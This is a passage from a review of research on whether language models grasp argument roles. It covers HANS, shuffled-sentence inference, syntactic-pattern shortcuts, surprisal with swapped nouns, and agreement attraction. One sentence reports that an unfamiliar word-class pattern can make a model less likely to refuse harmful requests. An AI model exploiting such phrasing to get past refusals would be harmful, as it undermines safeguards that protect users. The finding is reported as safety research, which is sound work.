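| Shared constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | Meaning of "unless" | 50% |
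| Shared constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | Meaning of "said" | 22% |

The shared-words and shared-sequence traps test argument structure, because in each the hypothesis gives a verb the wrong agent or patient. The shared-constituent trap mostly tests other knowledge, such as what "unless" means. The senators have the same role in "Unless the senators ran" and "The senators ran", so a model could assign every role correctly and still get the inference wrong. Errors on this trap are therefore weak evidence about whether models understand who did what to whom.

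McCoy and colleagues also chose nouns and verbs that remain plausible when the subject and object are swapped, so that models could not use plausibility to find the answer. For example, senators can mention artists and artists can mention senators. Where an item depended on a verb's possible uses, they chose only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant use in the MNLI training pairs.

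### What BERT did with them

When the hypothesis does follow, BERT was right on 95% of the shared-word pairs, 99% of the sequence pairs and 98% of the constituent pairs. When it does not follow, BERT was right on 16%, 4% and 16%. The six figures average about 55%, but this hides the fact that BERT answered "yes" to almost every pair. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT again ten times and got an average of 52% on HANS. Their models answered "yes" to 94.7% of the pairs.

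Crowd workers found HANS hard too, scoring 76%, while three linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) and when it didn't (77%), so they weren't just matching words.

McCoy and colleagues favour the view that BERT had the grammar but did not use it. Other researchers had found that BERT can match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, but MNLI almost never required it to apply that knowledge to inference. Amplifying some of a model's attention heads can also change its HANS answers.

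To test the explanation, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then scored essentially 100% on both halves of all three traps. It could have learned to work out the roles or memorised the patterns, so they repeated the experiment with some patterns left out of the training. BERT transferred well to some of the omitted patterns, getting 100% of the simple swaps right.

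When the training data included passive premises with correct active hypotheses but none with false ones, BERT accepted all the false hypotheses. When the data included only the false ones, it rejected all the correct ones. Apparently BERT had learned to answer "yes" to passive premises in the first case and "no" in the second, so it had replaced one shortcut with another and still wasn't using the roles in passives.

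### Shuffled sentences

If BERT-era models ignored word order, scrambling a sentence shouldn't change their answers much. To test this, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, randomly shuffled the words in each MNLI test pair 100 times, leaving no word in its original place. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 90.6% on the normal pairs. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave the right answer on at least one of the 100 shuffles.

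The 98.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a model guessing at random among three answers would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. A better measure is how often RoBERTa still gave the right answer after shuffling, on pairs it had originally answered correctly. It did so for 70.7% of shuffles, compared with about 33% for random guessing and 100% for a model that used only the words. So RoBERTa mostly ignored word order, but not completely. Results for Chinese were similar.

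Two experts in the task got 58% and 38% of 200 shuffled pairs right. But Sinha and colleagues had picked only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa answered correctly, so RoBERTa's score on this test was 100% by design.

The shuffling result is weaker evidence about argument structure than HANS, because it mostly shows that MNLI rarely requires word order. In one pair, about boats that lie close to bars and restaurants, a reader can guess the answer from the scrambled words because only one sensible statement fits them. Mahowald and colleagues measured the same redundancy in ordinary clauses. The HANS examples with swapped roles show how models perform when a test does require word order.

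Researchers found it fairly easy to make models reject scrambled text. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled sentence pairs. The share of pairs with at least one shuffled version that still got the correct label fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes a more direct method, in which BERT-type models learn to label shuffled text "invalid". After this training, the models stopped giving the original answer in most cases. But noticing that a sentence is scrambled is much easier than working out who did what to whom. "The author saved the lawyer" isn't scrambled, and a model that detected scrambled text perfectly could still label it as following from "The lawyer saved the author".

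### Too little order and too much

A model can fail by relying too much on word order as well as by ignoring it. Both failures often produce the same wrong "yes" on HANS, so telling them apart takes some care.

BERT wrongly inferred "The artist mentioned the senators" from "The senators mentioned the artist", and "The scientist shouted" from "The managers near the scientist shouted". A model that ignores word order makes both errors, because every word in the conclusion appears in the original sentence. A model that uses order crudely, by treating the nearest noun before a verb as its subject, rejects the first inference because the nouns have changed places, but accepts the second because "the scientist" comes right before "shouted". BERT's main problem was therefore ignoring order.

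These problems also need different fixes. Training on shuffled text could teach a model that order matters, but it would not discourage the model from relying on the nearest noun. It might even encourage this shortcut, because the shortcut works on most normal sentences and fails on scrambled ones.

### HANS scores since BERT

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, ran HANS on three Mistral models and on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They did badly when the prompt contained no solved examples, but much better with one. Bigger models did better. Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS sentences in the training data they checked, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. However, they report only overall accuracy, which can't show whether a model leans towards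 "yes".

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, do separate the two halves. Their Shortcut Suite tests include 3,000 HANS pairs for each trap. The table shows percentage accuracy when prompts contain no solved examples, alongside BERT's 2019 scores.

| Model | Shared words: follows | Does not follow | Shared sequence: follows | Does not follow | Shared constituent: follows | Does not follow |
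|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95 | 16 | 99 | 4 | 98 | 16 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 99.0 | 42.2 | 99.7 | 6.0 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9 | 96.2 | 57.9 | 73.9 | 48.8 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5 | 83.8 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 67.5 | 40.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81.3 | 97.7 | 88.6 | 48.6 | 77.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 73.5 | 96.7 | 80.0 |

Llama 2 13B behaves much like BERT, while Mistral 7B has the reverse bias. Mistral correctly rejected 96.2% of false hypotheses that shared words with the premise, but it also rejected nearly half of the true ones.

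GPT-4 and Gemini Pro almost always rejected hypotheses with swapped roles, including passive ones, so neither the word-only nor the first-noun shortcut can describe their behavior. Both did much worse when the hypothesis repeated a sequence of words from the premise, as expected of models that use word order but sometimes rely on it too much. For example, given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini Pro concluded that the professor had recommended the bankers and explained that the two statements were "syntactically identical".

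Modifiers can't fully explain the shared-sequence trap, since three of its five sentence types are garden paths. In one of these, "The managers heard the secretary resigned" is not supposed to imply "The managers heard the secretary", which is as debatable as the question about the policeman and the lights. Each type makes up a fifth of the false hypotheses, and GPT-4 got 26.5% of those hypotheses wrong, so its errors must come from at least two types.

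Adding solved examples to the prompt made several models worse. Yuan and colleagues used three random examples from MNLI, the dataset from which BERT had learned to rely on matching words. GPT-3.5's accuracy on false hypotheses that shared words with the premise fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, while its accuracy on true ones rose from 69.5% to 93.3%. In the Llama 2 family, only the 70-billion-parameter model got worse at rejecting false hypotheses. Its accuracy on those with shared words fell from 40.7% to 3.6%, while the 13-billion-parameter model's rose from 42.2% to 48.5% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 40.0% to 75.3%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but this doesn't hold in general, because GPT-4's accuracy on the same hypotheses hardly changed. Madaan and colleagues found that examples helped, probably by showing their base models what the task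 was.

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.0% to 94.0% on false hypotheses that repeated a constituent of the premise, but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% on false hypotheses that repeated a sequence of words from the premise. It greatly improved the accuracy of GPT-5, which was trained for reasoning, on garden-path questions.

GPT-4o scored 82% overall in the study by Min and colleagues. When they also gave it a graph of each sentence's meaning, which labels who did what to whom, the score rose to 87%. If GPT-4o failed only because it couldn't find the roles, the graphs should have fixed most of its errors. The gain may have been small partly because an automatic program drew the graphs and sometimes got them wrong. Min and colleagues attribute the improvement itself simply to the graphs making small differences between sentences stand out, which pushed GPT-4o towards "no".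 With the graphs, it gave 1,759 more "no" answers on HANS and 2,274 more on MNLI, where its accuracy fell from 91% to 75%.

The newest scores for the separate halves come from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned two small models from 2024 on a portion of MNLI:

| Model | MNLI | HANS, follows | HANS, does not follow |
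|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |

This is a milder form of BERT's pattern, in models with far more training. Gao and colleagues then changed the training objective to reward answers that fit a written description of the right approach and penalise answers that fit a description of the shortcut. Accuracy on the false hypotheses rose to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen. These results are good evidence that models still learn the shortcut from MNLI, but poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are much larger and don't get their skills from MNLI.

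### Patterns that stand in for a subject

Models can also rely on the sequence of word classes, a more abstract cue than shared words. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that a model still answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

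They propose that models come to associate a pattern with a subject area, such as geography, when the two often occur together in training. To test this, they fine-tuned open OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. The examples paired people, places, organisations and creative works with facts about them, such as a city with its country, and each subject area had its own word-class pattern. The wording was deliberately neutral so that it didn't reveal the subject. For example, a sentence might say only that a city "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country.

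They then changed the wording and tested each fact with its own subject's pattern and with another subject's pattern. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Wording | Own subject's pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same classes | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 84% | 50% |

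The most striking result is in the antonym row, where replacing key words with their opposites made no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. When the pattern changed, the smaller models lost about as much as the 13-billion-parameter model, so size didn't help. But when random words filled the right pattern, the larger model scored only 13%. It didn't answer just any nonsense that fitted the pattern in the controlled experiment, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not a typical example.

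The design also made the association hard to avoid, because all the sentences were neutral and the pattern was nearly the only clue to which fact the researchers wanted. Someone told that Paris "shares an established relationship" with something, in a pattern that had always gone with musical genres, might reasonably be unsure whether to say "France". So part of the drop in accuracy when the pattern changes is what we would expect from a sensible learner.

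Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on labelling the sentiment of tweets and on an inference task. When the instructions used synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy on the tweets was 69% with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones, and on the inference task it was 44% and 21%. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on the inference task barely changed (84% and 81%). The researchers also found that an unfamiliar pattern can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

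These comparisons are weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A model that fails on a prompt for any reason will probably fail on a close rewording too, so this way of sorting the patterns would produce some of the gap by itself. GPT-4o also did better on the inference task when the instructions contained antonyms or random words (89%) than when they contained synonyms (44%), which is hard to explain by reliance on familiar patterns. Shaib and colleagues call their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the models trained on these instructions. They tested no reasoning models.

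These experiments provide only limited evidence about argument structure. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same pattern of word classes, so a model that relied on such patterns alone couldn't tell who bit whom. The experiments show that models can pick up such a cue, but they include no examples with swapped roles, so they can't show whether the cue overrides roles that a model has identified.

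### Rewording problems in arithmetic

In *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025), Williamson, Ji and Dwyer look for a similar effect in school math word problems. They argue that models often have the mathematical ability to solve a problem but fail because its sentence structure is unfamiliar.

They scored each problem's difficulty with a measure from dependency locality theory, an account of why some sentences strain human memory. It has three parts. *Integration* counts the nouns, names, numbers and verbs that stand between a word and the word it depends on. *Storage* counts the grammatical expectations still open at a given point, such as the verb a reader expects after "Melissa". *Discourse* counts the new things and events that the problem mentions. The formula is

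difficulty = (total integration ÷ total discourse) + (highest storage ÷ number of words) + total discourse

On GSM8K, a set of multi-step problems, the problems that each of the five open models failed had higher scores on average than the ones it solved. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average score was 29.0 on problems it failed and 23.9 on problems it solved. The link between score and failure was weaker on simpler problems, and on the MultiArith set it was significant for only one model.

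The formula's first two terms are ratios, but the last is a plain count, which is 5 for "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday". Williamson and colleagues describe the score as independent of length, but the count grows as a problem gets longer and probably makes up most of a score in the twenties. Longer problems also tend to need more steps of arithmetic, so the higher scores on failed problems may reflect harder mathematics as much as harder grammar.

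Rewording the problems that a model fails gives better evidence. For each failed problem, Williamson and colleagues found one with a similar sentence structure that the same model had solved. They had Llama 3 rewrite the failed problem to resemble the solved one, then asked the original model the reworded question.

| Model | GSM8K before | After rewording | Share of failed problems recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
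| Granite 7B | 24.0% | 35.7% | 15% |
| Gemma 7B | 37.8% | 46.0% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3% | 59.7% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 83.3% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.5% | 88.9% | 28% |

These gains are upper limits, because Williamson and colleagues reworded only the problems that the models had failed. Rewording the solved problems too would probably have turned some right answers into wrong ones. They also didn't compare their rewrites with ordinary paraphrases, so it isn't clear that matching the structure of a solved problem mattered. A second try in any new wording might have fixed many of the same errors.

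Judging by the ten sample rewrites, the gains suggest that the models had trouble with unfamiliar or cluttered wording rather than with who did what. The rewrites shorten and reorder the problems and remove distractions, but who does what stays the same in all ten. One problem tells a story about Rachel's birthday and a trip to the circus before it gets to the seven tickets at $44 each, and its rewrite cuts most of the story. Another rewrite changes "If he spent 47 bucks on a new game" to "He spends 47 dollars on a new game".

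A test of roles would need pairs of problems in which misreading a role changes the answer. If Ann starts with ten apples, she has seven after "Ann gave Ben three apples" and thirteen after "Ann was given three apples by Ben". A model that took the first noun as the giver would answer seven both times, and difficulty with long sentences would not explain the mistake, because both sentences are short.

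## Word probabilities when arguments are swapped or a modifier intervenes

Comprehension questions and inference tests require a model to give an answer, which can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with grammar, such as a bias towards "yes". Researchers can instead use the word probabilities that a language model already computes. They can swap two nouns, or insert a third before the verb, and check whether the verb becomes less likely.

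### The waitress and the customer

The surprisal effect that Lee and colleagues measure, a verb's surprisal in an odd context minus its surprisal in a sensible one, depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities:

surprisal effect = log₂ [P(verb | sensible context) ÷ P(verb | odd context)]

Suppose a model gives "served" a probability of 0.8 after "which customer the waitress" and 0.2 after "which waitress the customer". The surprisals are 0.32 and 2.32 bits, so the effect of swapping the nouns is 2 bits. Probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002 also give 2 bits. A positive effect means the order of the nouns changes the prediction, but the model may barely expect the verb in either order.

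Lee and colleagues computed the effect for three sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of RoBERTa, all from 2018 or 2019. They took their sentences from two earlier studies, which had changed the sentences in three ways and recorded people's N400 responses. The N400 is an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it is stronger when the word is less expected.

| Change | Pairs | Sensible | Odd | People's N400 | Models' surprisal effect |
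|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the nouns | 120 | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served | Hardly differs | Smallest |
| Change the verb form | 96 | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring | Hardly differs | Largest by far |
| Replace a noun | 120 | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | Differs | In between |

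GPT-2 small showed no sensitivity to swapped nouns. The larger models showed some, but less than they showed to a replaced noun. Lee and colleagues infer that the models rely more on particular words than on the relation between a verb and its arguments.

Swapping the nouns had the smallest effect, and it is the only change that leaves the same words in both versions. The other two changes are weaker tests of roles because a model can detect them with the word-only shortcut. "Illustrator" and "hired" probably appear together in more texts than "readers" and "hired", so a model can react to the replaced noun without working out who hired whom. The changed verb form is an even weaker test. Both versions begin "The hearty meal was", so a model needs only to have learned whether "devoured" or "devouring" more often follows "meal was".

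A network's final probabilities could miss information present in its earlier layers, so Lee and colleagues also ran their layer-by-layer probes, which judge whether a verb suits its context, on four of the models. The probes were almost perfect on changed verb forms in every model, but this shows little because the "-ed" or "-ing" ending is enough to identify the answer. On the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance in GPT-2 small and reached about 70% in GPT-2 medium and BERT-large, and 80–90% in RoBERTa-large. In RoBERTa, accuracy on the swapped nouns fell from 90% in the middle layers to 70% at the end, so the last layer kept less information about whether the verb fitted the roles than the middle layers had.

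A model might also do badly because it confuses the two nouns. Lee and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-large by finding the attention head in each model that attended most strongly from the verb to its subject. With swapped nouns, GPT-2's head gave 53% of its attention to the subject and 18–19% to the object, while RoBERTa's gave about 70% and 5–6%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models probably identify the roles correctly but fail to use them when judging the verb.

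The data do not fully support that conclusion. In clauses like "which customer the waitress served", the subject is always the noun just before the verb, or separated from it only by "had". A head that attended to the nearest preceding noun would produce the same figures, but would fail when a modifier came between the subject and the verb.

### What the comparison with people shows

People's early response to swapped nouns is weak, so it is unfair to fault a model for reacting weakly too, and GPT-2 small does resemble people here. When the verb form changes instead, people's early response is just as weak, but the effect is large in every model. Unlike the models, people seem to process the two changes alike, as they would if both depended on one slow step of matching a verb to its roles.

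People also notice the swap soon afterwards. Reversing the roles produces a later brain response, the P600, which *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) models. The paper also independently finds that GPT-2 tends to underestimate how surprising a role reversal is. When people have time to fill in the missing verb, their choices differ sharply between the two orders. A model's understanding should therefore be judged against these untimed choices rather than the early N400, and GPT-2 falls short by that standard.

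These results all come from small models that are at least seven years old. Lee and colleagues suggested repeating the test on Llama and the Pythia models, but nobody appears to have published it for the large models of 2025 and 2026. Indirect evidence suggests the weakness would shrink. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected every false inference that reused the premise's words, including those with swapped roles. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) reports that, when sentences differed in grammar, Llama 2 represented those with the same roles as more alike than those with opposite roles. Neither test involves predicting a verb, though, so a model could pass either one and still assign a high probability to "served" after the wrong noun.

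### How much does BERT notice?

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT on 88 sentences from the same brain study, and the result depends heavily on the scoring. BERT-large gave the verb a higher probability in the sensible order for 86.4% of the items, and BERT-base for 75.0%. When Ettinger required the gap in probability to be larger than 0.01, the figures fell to 43.2% and 31.8%. Among people, the average gap was 0.233.

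The threshold is hard to meet for sentences that many verbs could complete. In the second pair of invented probabilities above, 0.008 and 0.002, the verb is four times as likely in the sensible order, but the pair still fails. Many of Ettinger's sentences are like this, since people often didn't agree on a single verb. So BERT's predictions usually did depend on the order of the nouns, but far less than people's did.

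BERT-large's top prediction was "served" for both "which customer the waitress had ___" and "which waitress the customer had ___", although its probability was 0.6 lower in the second case. Ettinger reads this as a weakness in knowledge of events, or of what roles imply, rather than insensitivity to word order.

Ettinger also replaced one noun at a time with a vague word such as "one". With both nouns intact, the correct verb was among BERT-large's top five guesses 37.5% of the time. This fell to 18.2% when the object was replaced and 21.6% when the subject was. BERT-base changed much less, from 27.3% to 26.1% and 22.7% respectively. Since BERT-base predicts the verb about equally well from one noun as from two, it can't be relying much on how the two are related.

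Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald reached a more favourable conclusion by examining the nouns instead of the verb. They trained probes on BERT and GPT-2 to tell subjects from objects in ordinary English sentences, using 864 of each, then tested them on sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef". In the early layers, the probes relied mostly on the noun itself, so they tended to label "onion" an object wherever it appeared. In the later layers, they correctly identified it as the subject. When the researchers shuffled words by up to two places, the probes fell to near chance on nouns in such unusual roles, so approximate position in the sentence could not explain their success.

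Lee and colleagues object that the swapped sentences were generated automatically from ordinary text, so differences in word frequency or animacy (whether a noun refers to something living) might explain the result. Animacy probably doesn't explain the onion result, because it would predict the wrong answer. A more serious limit is that the probes detect grammatical roles. They show that a model represents the noun before the verb differently from the noun after it, which is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that the model makes little use of this difference when predicting the verb.

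### How animacy can pass for knowledge of roles

Animacy is a more serious problem when researchers compare the probabilities of whole sentences. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, scored pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". For models that read left to right, the score is the sum of the logarithms of the word probabilities:

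score = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …

For BERT and RoBERTa, Kauf and colleagues hid the words in turn and summed the log probabilities the model gave them. A model gets a pair right if the plausible sentence scores higher, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly for each model and for the averaged human ratings.

| | Person and thing swapped (teacher, laptop) | Two people swapped (nanny, boy) | Two people swapped (cop, criminal) | Thing replaced (won the award, won the battle) |
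|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 128 | 129 | 38 | 395 |
| BERT-large | 95 | 77 | 89 | 86 |
| RoBERTa-large | 98 | 78 | 79 | 91 |
| GPT-2 XL | 95 | 74 | 84 | 88 |
| GPT-J 6B | 93 | 75 | 82 | 89 |
| MPT-30B | 97 | 84 | 89 | 93 |
| People | 100 | 95 | 100 | 99 |

A left-to-right model can appear to have near-perfect knowledge of who buys what, as in the first column, without connecting the buyer with the thing bought. In "The laptop bought the teacher", the penalty comes at "bought", before the teacher has appeared, because laptops don't buy things. The model needs only to have learned that "bought" rarely follows a lifeless noun. This is real knowledge about the verb's arguments, but it concerns one argument at a time.

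Animacy can't show who did what in "The nanny tutored the boy", because both the subject and the object are people. Accuracy dropped to 74–84% on such sentences. Lee and colleagues therefore suspect that Kauf's good results, like some other evidence for role knowledge, reflect animacy.

Kauf and colleagues argue that animacy can't be the whole explanation. In "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", both candidates for the last noun are inanimate, and the models averaged 89%. In pairs like "The cop is arresting the criminal", both participants are people, and the average was 85%. Both scores fall between the 96% for pairs like the teacher and the laptop and the 78% for pairs like the nanny and the boy. They propose that the models distinguish possible events from impossible ones well, and likely events from unlikely ones less well. The averages fit this proposal, although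 the cop set has only 38 pairs.

A swapped pair tests role assignment and world knowledge together. To prefer "The craftsman taught the trainee" to "The trainee taught the craftsman", a model has to assign the roles correctly and know that craftsmen usually teach trainees. Four of the five models got this pair wrong, and we can't tell from the score whether they confused the roles or lacked the fact. Some answers scored as errors were not clearly wrong. Most models preferred "The dentist assisted the orderly", but the people tested also slightly preferred it.

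The method also can't test whether models use grammar in the sentences that depend on it most. "The cheerleader kissed the quarterback" and its reverse are equally plausible, so a model should score them about the same whether it assigns the roles perfectly or ignores them. Kauf and colleagues used 134 such pairs as a control, and the models scored them alike.

Across seven left-to-right models, accuracy on pairs of people rose steadily with the number of parameters, while accuracy on pairs like the teacher and the laptop was high even for the smallest model. This is the best hint in these studies that the weakness with swapped nouns is limited to small models. It also fits the animacy account, since a small model would learn the easy cue first.

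### A noun between the subject and its verb

These swapped pairs cannot rule out the nearest-noun shortcut, because the subject is next to its verb in all of them. A modifier can put another noun next to the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets is rusty". Since a present-tense verb in English must match its subject in number, the test is whether a model gives "is" a higher probability than "are".

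People sometimes make a verb agree with the wrong noun. They say "The key to the cabinets are" more often than "The key to the cabinet are", and they read the incorrect "are" faster after "cabinets" than after "cabinet". Psychologists call it *agreement attraction* when a noun with no grammatical connection to the verb makes the wrong form seem acceptable. In reading experiments, the effect appears reliably only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrong. A common explanation is that the plural verb prompts readers to search their memory for a plural noun, and they find "cabinets".

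Language models show agreement attraction too. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) describes earlier work by Ryu and Lewis, who reproduced the human effect in surprisal and found that it was stronger when a model gave more attention to the intervening noun relative to the real subject.

In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó tested whether models show the whole human pattern, including the cases where people show no effect. An effect here means that the verb becomes easier for people to read, or less surprising for a model, when the other noun differs in number from the subject. The paper compared eleven left-to-right models from the GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma 3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters, against reading times from a 2009 study.

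| Sentence | Verb form | People | Models showing the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the posters were … | Wrong | Easier | 11 of 11 |
| The slogans on the poster was … | Wrong | No effect | 9 of 11 |
| The marines who the officer want … | Wrong | Easier | 8 of 11 |
| The marine who the officers want … | Right | No effect | 10 of 11 |

With the prepositional modifier "on the posters", the models agreed with one another and mostly with people. The plural "posters" made the wrong verb "were" 2.4 bits less surprising, or about five times as probable. Attraction of this size doesn't mean that the models took "posters" for the subject, because "were" remained about 5 bits more surprising than "was", or roughly thirty times less probable.

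The results for the relative clause were much less consistent. The interfering noun, "marines", comes first, and the subject of "want" is "officer", right beside the verb, so choosing the verb to match the nearest noun would give the correct form. No model reproduced the human pattern. In many conditions the verb was easier for some models but harder or no different for others. For nearly all of them, a correct plural verb was less surprising after a singular "marine", although the theory of attraction predicts that a mismatched noun should make a correct verb harder.

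Von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that transformers don't explain how people process agreement. Their result is narrower evidence about argument structure, because the models still strongly preferred the right verb in relative clauses, with an average surprisal of 11.2 bits against 16.5 for the wrong verb. The way other nouns disturbed that preference varied. A model can identify subjects well and still be disturbed by other nouns in ways that people are not.

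Von der Malsburg and Padó raise the possibility that the disturbances also come from the training text, but leave the question to later work. If people write "The key to the cabinets are" often enough, a model that predicts text well will learn to predict it. Larger models did not behave more like people. The two Gemma 3 models deviated most on relative clauses, and the older GPT models least.

### A rule that models use on the way

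The nearest-noun shortcut is visible during training. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times from different starting points. At each saved checkpoint, they tested which verb form the model gave higher probability after subjects like "The athlete" or "The athletes near the bike".

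The average score rose slowly and smoothly, but scores in the separate conditions did not. The models first gave higher probability to the more common verb form, "is" over "are" and "know" over "knows", regardless of the subject. They then began to match the verb to the noun immediately before it. Accuracy jumped on simple sentences and fell on sentences where a noun of the other number came between the subject and the verb. After that, all the conditions improved together.

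Michaelov and Arnett suggest that these phases arise because transformers learn the statistics of single words first, then pairs of words, then longer sequences. They leave open whether the later improvement reflects a grammatical rule or only the statistics of longer sequences. The models are small and the modifiers are all prepositional phrases, so the phases may not hold for other constructions. A small model that fails on "The key to the cabinets" may be at a stage it would get past with more training.

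### A probe that attaches the verb to the wrong noun

A verb form reveals only a choice between singular and plural. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked inside the networks for the link between the verb and its subject. They used *structural probes*, which look for a whole sentence tree at once. The probe learns a matrix B that turns the difference between two words' representations into a distance:

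d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B until this distance approximates the number of grammatical links between the two words. In "The mouse by the cat moves", "mouse" is one link from "moves" and "cat" is two. A program recovers the tree by connecting all the words using the shortest distances.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained their probes on more than 11,000 English sentences, using layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, and tested them on 80,000 constructed sentences. A single prepositional phrase was enough to cause errors. In sentences like the one about the mouse, the probe tended to link the verb to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and it produced more wrong trees than correct ones. BERT, which can use the words both before and after a given word, did somewhat better.

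The probe did worse when the two nouns had the same number, the reverse of what agreement tests show. This is because an agreement test can't detect a wrong attachment when the numbers match. In "The key to the cabinet is rusty", a model that attached "is" to "cabinet" would still choose the right verb form. With "cabinets", the test would expose the mistake, but the mismatch with "is" may also help the network avoid it.

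Diego-Simón and colleagues give reasons to suspect that the error comes from the probe rather than the models. Most links in the probe's training text join neighbouring words, which would teach any probe to favour short distances. Accuracy fell by about 0.4 when adverbs stretched the distance between a subject and its verb to three words, even with no other noun present. The models may also store grammar in a form that one matrix can't extract. The agreement results support this suspicion, because models much smaller than Mistral 7B prefer the correct verb by a wide margin after the same kind of modifier. But the researchers don't rule out that the networks represent the tree imperfectly, and this experiment can't settle the question.

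### Three more words

Agreement after one modifier rules out the nearest-noun shortcut but not the first-noun shortcut, since in "The key to the cabinets" the first noun is the subject. A nested clause can defeat both:

*The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red.*

The subject of "holds" is "man", which is neither the first noun nor the noun nearest the verb. Those two nouns are both plural, so a model that matched the verb to either one would predict "hold".

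Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences with one clause nested inside another, where "holds" was the inner verb and "are" the outer one. Without the phrase "near the cabinets", the models made almost no errors on "holds". With it, they fell below chance, preferring the wrong verb more often than the right one. They stayed above chance on "are", although its subject is further away, so distance alone doesn't explain the failure. Italian speakers in an earlier experiment also found the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance.

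Lakretz and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in recursive processing, the ability to handle one structure inside another of the same kind. The paper's title is broader than its result, because GPT-2 fell below chance only when the three nouns were plural, singular and plural, as in the example. When they were singular, plural and singular ("The key that the men near the cabinet hold"), both shortcuts again give the wrong answer, but GPT-2 handled these sentences. A general inability to nest clauses should have caused failures on both patterns.

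The difference probably comes from a preference for the plural verb. English marks the singular form with "-s", and Lakretz and colleagues note that all their models erred more with singular subjects. "Hold" is also more common in text than "holds", and Michaelov and Arnett's models first learned to prefer the more common form. So GPT-2 follows the surrounding nouns when they also favour "hold", but not when they favour "holds".

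Lampinen (2024) objected that the comparison with people was unfair because people in these experiments get instructions and practice, while the models had to complete the sentences without any preparation. Lampinen tested two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Two example sentences in the prompt gave the models less information than the human participants had received. Even so, the smaller version did at least as well as people and surpassed them on the more complex sentences, while the larger one beat people on almost all the nested structures. Both versions improved with eight examples. Lappin (2026) reviews the exchange in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*.

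The dispute depends on what the examples do. If they taught the models how to handle nesting, the original failure would show that the models lacked this ability. But two sentences are very little to learn English agreement from, and copying their pattern of singular and plural verbs would fail when the nouns change number. More likely, the examples indicate what kind of text to expect, and the model applies grammar it already had. In that case, Lakretz and colleagues measured what GPT-2 does by default, and Lampinen measured what a larger model can do when given examples first.

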